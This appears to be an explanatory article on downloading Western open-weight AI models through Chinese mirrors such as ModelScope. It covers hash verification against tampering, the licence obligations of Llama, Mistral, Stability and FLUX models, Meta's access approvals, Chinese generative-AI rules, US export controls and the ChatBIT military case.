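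HF-Mirror is less helpful with gated models. To download Llama 3.1 8B through it, users still need a Hugging Face access token and Meta's approval, which are difficult to get when Hugging Face is blocked. A guide on GitCode describes this route but recommends ModelScope because it needs no authorisation. ModelScope can restrict access too, but the LLM-Research copy of the model doesn't have an approval step.

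HF-Mirror has also had reliability problems. The developer of pyVideoTrans, a video translation program that uses the site by default, reports on a help page that it has become increasingly unstable, with timeouts and "too many requests" errors. The developer's first suggestion is to download directly from Hugging Face through a VPN or proxy. The help page has no date or failure rate, so it does not show how common the problem is now.

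In *ModelScope Review*, the blogger pickuma describes ModelScope as fast from networks in China but found that speeds from the US east coast ranged from solid to slow. The review gives no measurements. For most users of these copies, the speed in China matters more.

MindNLP also supports Gitee AI, wisemodel and AI快站. It warns that no single mirror has every model, but does not compare the sites' size or reliability, or explain how they handle gated models. A developer who can't find a model on ModelScope may have to try several of these sites.

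Some models are copied again from ModelScope to other sites. The GitCode page for Nous Research's *Hermes 3*, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, is labelled as a real-time mirror of the ModelScope repository. A mistake in the ModelScope version would therefore be copied to GitCode.

### Missing, late and altered copies

pickuma advises teams that mainly use Llama or Mistral to stay on Hugging Face, because the ModelScope mirror "lags or skips a release". The review gives no examples, and ModelScope was quick with both Llama 2 and Llama 3. Delays seem more likely for less popular models, and for later corrections to a model that somebody has already copied. Unless the copying is automatic, the uploader has to notice the change and upload the files again.

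Altered files can be more dangerous than outdated ones, which are usually a nuisance. Somebody could change the weights so that the model behaves differently, or add harmful code to the repository. The launch command in weixin_43499674's guide includes "trust-remote-code", an option that lets vLLM run Python code that comes with a model. With it on, a malicious file in a copied repository could run on the user's machine. Llama doesn't need this option, because vLLM already includes the code for its architecture.

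Users can check for changes by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. The common method SHA-256 produces 64 characters whether the file is a single word or several gigabytes, and even a tiny change gives a completely different result. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file and keep its SHA-256 hash the same.

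SWIFT's download code includes a function for validating files and refers to a file hash, so it apparently checks each download against a hash from ModelScope. Such a check catches files damaged during the download. It can't catch a file that somebody changed before uploading, because ModelScope would calculate the hash from the changed version.

To detect that kind of change, the user can compare the hash of the ModelScope download with the hash from the original repository. Hugging Face displays the SHA-256 hash of each large file, including the weights, and the user can calculate the download's hash with a tool such as sha256sum on Linux. If the hashes match, the files are identical. The user needs to check every weight file, since large models come in several parts, and to compare the smaller configuration and code files as well.

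China blocks the site that hosts the original hashes, but a colleague abroad can send a 64-character hash in a message much more easily than 16 GB of weights. A hash from HF-Mirror is weaker evidence, because the user then has to trust another intermediary.

A mismatch can occur without tampering. The uploader may have converted the model to another format or split it into different files, or the developer may have updated the original since. Checking the dates and file sizes can help rule these out. If the difference remains unexplained, it is safer to get the model from another source.

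## What the licences and the law require

A matching hash shows that a ModelScope copy is identical to the original, but not that the uploader had the right to post it. Most Western developers attach conditions to their weights, and these conditions still apply when the files come from another site. Mistral AI's research licence covers any use of a model, wherever the user got it. Under Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, anyone who uses or distributes the weights accepts the terms, even without clicking a button. A developer who downloads Llama 2 from ModelScope therefore has the same obligations to Meta as one who downloads it from Hugging Face.

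### What each licence allows

Meta writes a new licence for each Llama release. The biggest change came with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, when Meta dropped its ban on using Llama to improve other language models, according to the comparison *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024). Developers can now train another model on text that Llama generates, but if they distribute the result, its name must begin with "Llama". Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) keeps this rule.

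Stable Diffusion's licence terms became stricter. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for the early versions, allows commercial use and redistribution by companies of any size. For newer versions, Stability AI (2024) limits free use to people and organisations with less than $1 million in annual revenue.

Black Forest Labs, a developer of image generators, uses two licences for its FLUX.1 models. According to a copy of the company's model list, it released [schnell], the fast version, under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with few conditions. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* covers the [dev] version. Mistral AI also uses Apache 2.0 for some models, including Mistral 7B.

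| Licence and date | Example | Conditions for redistributing | Conditions for using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | Include the licence and Meta's notice | Follow the acceptable use policy; do not improve other language models with it; ask Meta first if over 700 million monthly users |
| Llama 3, 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 | As for Llama 2, plus a "Built with Meta Llama 3" label | As for Llama 2 |
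| Llama 3.1 to 4, July 2024 to April 2025 | Llama 3.1 | Include the licence and notice; display "Built with Llama" | As for Llama 2, but training other models is allowed if their names begin with "Llama" |
| Apache 2.0, January 2004 | Mistral 7B, FLUX.1 [schnell] | Include the licence; keep notices; mark changed files | No limits on purpose or company size |
| Mistral AI Research License, undated | Mistral Large 2 | Include the licence and notice; no distribution by commercial entities | Non-commercial research only |
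| CreativeML Open RAIL-M, 22 August 2022 | Early Stable Diffusion | Include the licence; make its use restrictions binding on recipients; mark changed files | Avoid listed uses, such as giving medical advice |
| Stability AI Community License, 5 July 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Include the licence and notice; display "Powered by Stability AI" | Register for commercial use; stay below $1 million in annual revenue; do not build other foundation models with it |
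| FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License, undated | FLUX.1 [dev] | Include the licence and notice; distribute for non-commercial purposes only | No commercial, military or surveillance use of the model, though users may sell most images |

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which covers later FLUX models, also requires users to either filter out unlawful or infringing content or review the images before sharing them.

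### Passing Llama on without Meta's approval

Meta can take up to a few days to review a request to download Llama from Hugging Face, according to its *Getting the models*. When a user called HLearning asked on Hugging Face whether Meta rejected every account from China, several people replied that it had rejected them too. One suggested reapplying with a different country. Another invited everyone to copy the files from their own repositories, so ModelScope was not the only source of unofficial copies.

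Meta's rejection message gives no reason. In another thread, *Reject without reason?*, JasonLee996 asked for one, and a user replied that Meta does not distribute Llama 3.1 to citizens of China and Russia. That user did not speak for Meta, and the licence grants worldwide rights. In *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, liangzi001 described a similar rejection for another Meta model, which picks out objects in images. The developer had given China as their country and could not submit a corrected application. These complaints show that Meta rejects some applicants in China, but not how many it approves.

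Llama 3 8B can be downloaded from ModelScope without the authentication that Hugging Face requires, according to weixin_43499674's *Meta-Llama-3-8B Ascend NPU 适配*.

The Llama licence probably allows ModelScope to distribute the model without vetting recipients. It lets users distribute Llama if they include the agreement and a short notice, and it does not require them to check who receives it. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* describes a very similar case, in which a developer builds an online library of downloadable models and adds Llama 3.2. Meta's example includes the notice file but does not mention approving users.

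Meta could have made its approval a condition of redistributing Llama, but did not. ModelScope's copy keeps the licence but drops the approval step, so it is open to people Meta has turned away. This may well frustrate Meta's purpose, since the approval step can be seen as a safeguard. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, describe restricted access and licensing as two of the main ways that model hubs try to prevent misuse.

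A missing notice would be a clearer breach. weixin_43499674 lists eight files in the folder downloaded from ModelScope, and none is a licence or notice. The list may be abridged, so it is weak evidence that the repository lacks either file.

Meta is not known to have objected publicly to the ModelScope copies. Its FAQ names more than ten companies that host Llama, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Alibaba is not among them, but the list ends with "many others".

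Mistral AI may be stricter. In December 2024, a Hugging Face user asked the owners of an unofficial copy of a Mistral model to add the research licence "with gating" or take the model down (patrickvonplaten, 2024, *Legal issue(s)*). The owners added the licence. The same username appears on the official page for Mistral Large 2, so the request probably came from someone at the company. Yet Mistral's licence does not require redistributors to approve users either.

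Black Forest Labs has a stronger basis for objecting to an open copy of FLUX.1 [dev] than Meta has for Llama 2. Users must share their contact details and accept the FLUX.1 [dev] licence before downloading the model from Hugging Face, and the licence forbids getting around any "security or protection" the company uses. Llama 2's licence has no similar clause. It is debatable, however, whether a form counts as protection.

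### The 700-million-user limit

The more serious question about Llama is whether Alibaba itself had the right to distribute it. Under the Llama 2 licence, a company needs separate permission from Meta if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. Until Meta grants it, the company has none of the licence's rights, including the right to distribute the model.

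Llama 2 came out in July 2023, so the month that counts is June, as Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, pointed out. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao alone had 915 million active users during that year's "6.18" sale, according to QuestMobile figures reported by Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Alibaba, the Return of the E-commerce King?*

The sale runs from the end of May to 20 June, according to Statista's *Number of daily active app users during Mid-year Shopping Festival in China*, so it does not match the calendar month exactly. If Taobao had 700 million users or fewer in June, then at least 215 million of the people who opened it during the sale did so only in the last days of May. That is very unlikely, since the main shopping day is 18 June. Alibaba's other services would add to the total. Two years earlier, its Chinese shopping sites already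 had about 939 million monthly mobile users, according to Statista's *Number of mobile monthly active users across Alibaba's online shopping properties*.

Alibaba therefore almost certainly needed Meta's permission, but neither company has published any such permission. Without it, both the free copies on ModelScope and Alibaba's paid Llama services would breach the licence. Alibaba might be in breach even if an outside user had uploaded the files, because ModelScope would still be making them available.

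But Meta may have given permission privately. Companies rarely publish such agreements. Microsoft and Google both host Llama and presumably exceed the limit too, so Meta must also make them with large firms. A Gartner analyst told Robison that the clause seemed designed to stop big technology competitors from benefiting from Meta's work. Alibaba competes with Meta less directly than TikTok or Snapchat does, so Meta may have had little reason to refuse. Meta declined to comment to Robison on the clause or to Reuters on Alibaba's launch, so its silence is poor evidence either way.

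Meta applies the test separately to each version, using user numbers from the month before release, which was June 2024 for Llama 3.1 and March 2025 for Llama 4. A company that grows past 700 million users after a release keeps its rights to that version. Alibaba would have needed permission for each version unless its user numbers had fallen sharply.

A small company that downloads Llama from ModelScope is probably in a safer position. It accepts Meta's terms by using the model, and only its own users and those of its affiliates count towards the limit. But Meta's licence does not specify what happens if the distributor had no right to share the files. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs both state that recipients get their rights directly from the developer.

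### Limits on commercial distributors

Some of Mistral's models raise a harder licensing problem than Llama. Mistral's research licence forbids commercial entities from distributing the models, even free of charge. A reply to mrfakename in *License* quotes an earlier Mistral licence with a similar ban on supplying models "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free. ModelScope has copies of Ministral and Codestral, and Mistral released the 2024 versions of both under such licences.

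ModelScope belongs to a commercial company and helps it attract cloud customers, so hosting these models without permission would probably breach their licences. Mistral may have given permission. A mistralai account later appeared on ModelScope, which is consistent with some cooperation but does not show that Mistral runs the account or approved the earlier copies.

Stability AI's $1 million revenue limit is also a problem for Alibaba, which reported revenue of $32.29 billion for the three months to June 2023 (Alibaba, 2023). The licence ends all rights once a company and its affiliates pass the limit. *Incorrect statement on website related to Stability AI Community License* quotes a softer rule from Stability's website, under which a company needs a paid licence only if it exceeds the limit and uses the models in commercial products or services. Alibaba could argue that a free download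 is not a commercial product, but the licence counts distributing a service for commercial advantage as commercial use.

A Stability AI licence from December 2023 stated that distributing models on Hugging Face did not break its ban on hosted services. The July 2024 licence has no such exception. The early Stable Diffusion licence expressly allows hosting and redistribution, so Alibaba can share the versions it covers if it passes on the restrictions.

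The FLUX.1 [dev] licence lets companies test the model, but anyone distributing it must do so for non-commercial purposes and receive no direct or indirect payment from its use. A free copy on ModelScope might qualify, but renting out graphics cards to people who run that copy would make this much harder to argue.

### An Apache label on a Llama model

A developer who reads the licence on a model's page may still get the wrong terms. In July 2024 the Chinese freelancing site Proginn listed a Chinese version of Llama 3 8B made by ModelScope's staff. The listing, *Llama3中文8BAgent模型v1版本* (2024), gives the model's licence as Apache 2.0, although the description says the developers trained it from Meta's instruction-following model. On Hugging Face, ModelScope's *Llama3-Chinese-8B-Instruct-Agent-v1* carries the Llama 3 licence, and the last recorded change is labelled "fix license".

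Someone relying on the Apache label might ignore the acceptable use policy or use the model to train a competitor to Llama, which Meta's Llama 3 licence forbids.

ModelScope trained this model with LoRA, which adds small matrices to the original weights, but the weight files on Hugging Face total about 30 GB, far too much for those matrices alone. The files also contain Meta's weights, and ModelScope had no right to remove Meta's conditions from those. It could have released the matrices separately under Apache 2.0 if Llama 3's licence, like Llama 2's, lets developers own the changes they make.

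The Llama 3 licence is therefore the right one for the complete model. Proginn links to the ModelScope repository and may have copied the incorrect Apache label from it, or entered the label itself. The correction on Hugging Face appears to predate Proginn's listing by about three months, which suggests that the team noticed its own error early and that the wrong label remained elsewhere. Meta has not commented publicly on the case.

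Users can avoid this problem by checking which model a derivative started from and reading that model's licence too.

### Chinese rules for public services

When Alibaba Cloud added Llama 2 to ModelScope, it reminded developers to obey Chinese law and not to generate content that could harm the state's interests, as TechNode reported. China's measures on generative AI took effect about three weeks later.

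The measures apply to models offered to the public, not those offered only to business users, according to L-Squared. Public services must follow China's existing controls on online speech. Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo the security assessment and file with the CAC. A company could use Llama to summarise its own documents without filing, but a public chatbot built on the same weights would probably have to file.

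The measures apply less clearly to ModelScope when it only offers a file for download. If Hugging Face broke the rules by offering non-compliant models, as L-Squared suggested, ModelScope's copies of Llama would be a problem too. But Alibaba has shared them openly since 2023 with no publicly known penalty, so regulators probably do not treat offering a download as a public AI service.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee kept the draft ban on unfiled base models in its final security requirements for public AI services, TC260-003. A public chatbot built on Llama could therefore fail the requirements even if its developer had removed every forbidden answer.

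A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Developers should check its text before assuming that the base-model rule still applies. Even without that rule, they would have to file their own service where the 2023 measures require it and ensure that the service's answers comply with the speech controls.

### US export controls

American law has been less of an obstacle to sharing published weights with China. L-Squared noted in October 2023 that the Biden administration was reportedly considering export controls on future language models. In January 2025, the Commerce Department adopted controls on the weights of the most advanced models but exempted published weights. In May 2025, it announced that it would rescind the rule.

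The exemption followed the general principle that US export rules do not cover technology available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Mistral 7B and FLUX.1 [schnell] fit that description well. Llama fits it less clearly because Meta requires approval and sets conditions, and FLUX.1 [dev] less clearly still because its licence restricts distribution. The US government has revised its AI export rules repeatedly, so anyone uploading a new model should check the current version.

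Black Forest Labs forbids users from passing FLUX.1 [dev] to anyone on a government's restricted-party list, which includes a number of Chinese companies and universities. The ban is part of the licence contract, so it could apply even if export law allowed the transfer. A hub cannot enforce it if people can download the model without logging in.

The same licence forbids users from disguising their location "through IP proxying or other methods". Read literally, this could apply to a developer in China who uses a VPN to download the model from Hugging Face. But the clause appears among the export and sanctions terms, so it is probably aimed mainly at people hiding that they are in a sanctioned country.

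### The limits of a ban on military use

Llama 2's acceptable use policy prohibits military uses, warfare and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military subjects. Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and contrary to its policy.

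Reuters did not trace the weights to ModelScope, and the researchers could have got them in many other ways. The case would be much the same if they had downloaded them directly from Meta, because the company cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what it generates, as its FAQ explains. Meta learned of ChatBIT only through the researchers' paper or from people who had read it.

Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks the policy and require them to delete the weights, but it cannot remove the files from their computers itself. Disputes under the licence go to courts in California, which have little practical power over a military institute in Beijing. A ban like this works best on companies with business or assets abroad, because they have something to lose if Meta sues.
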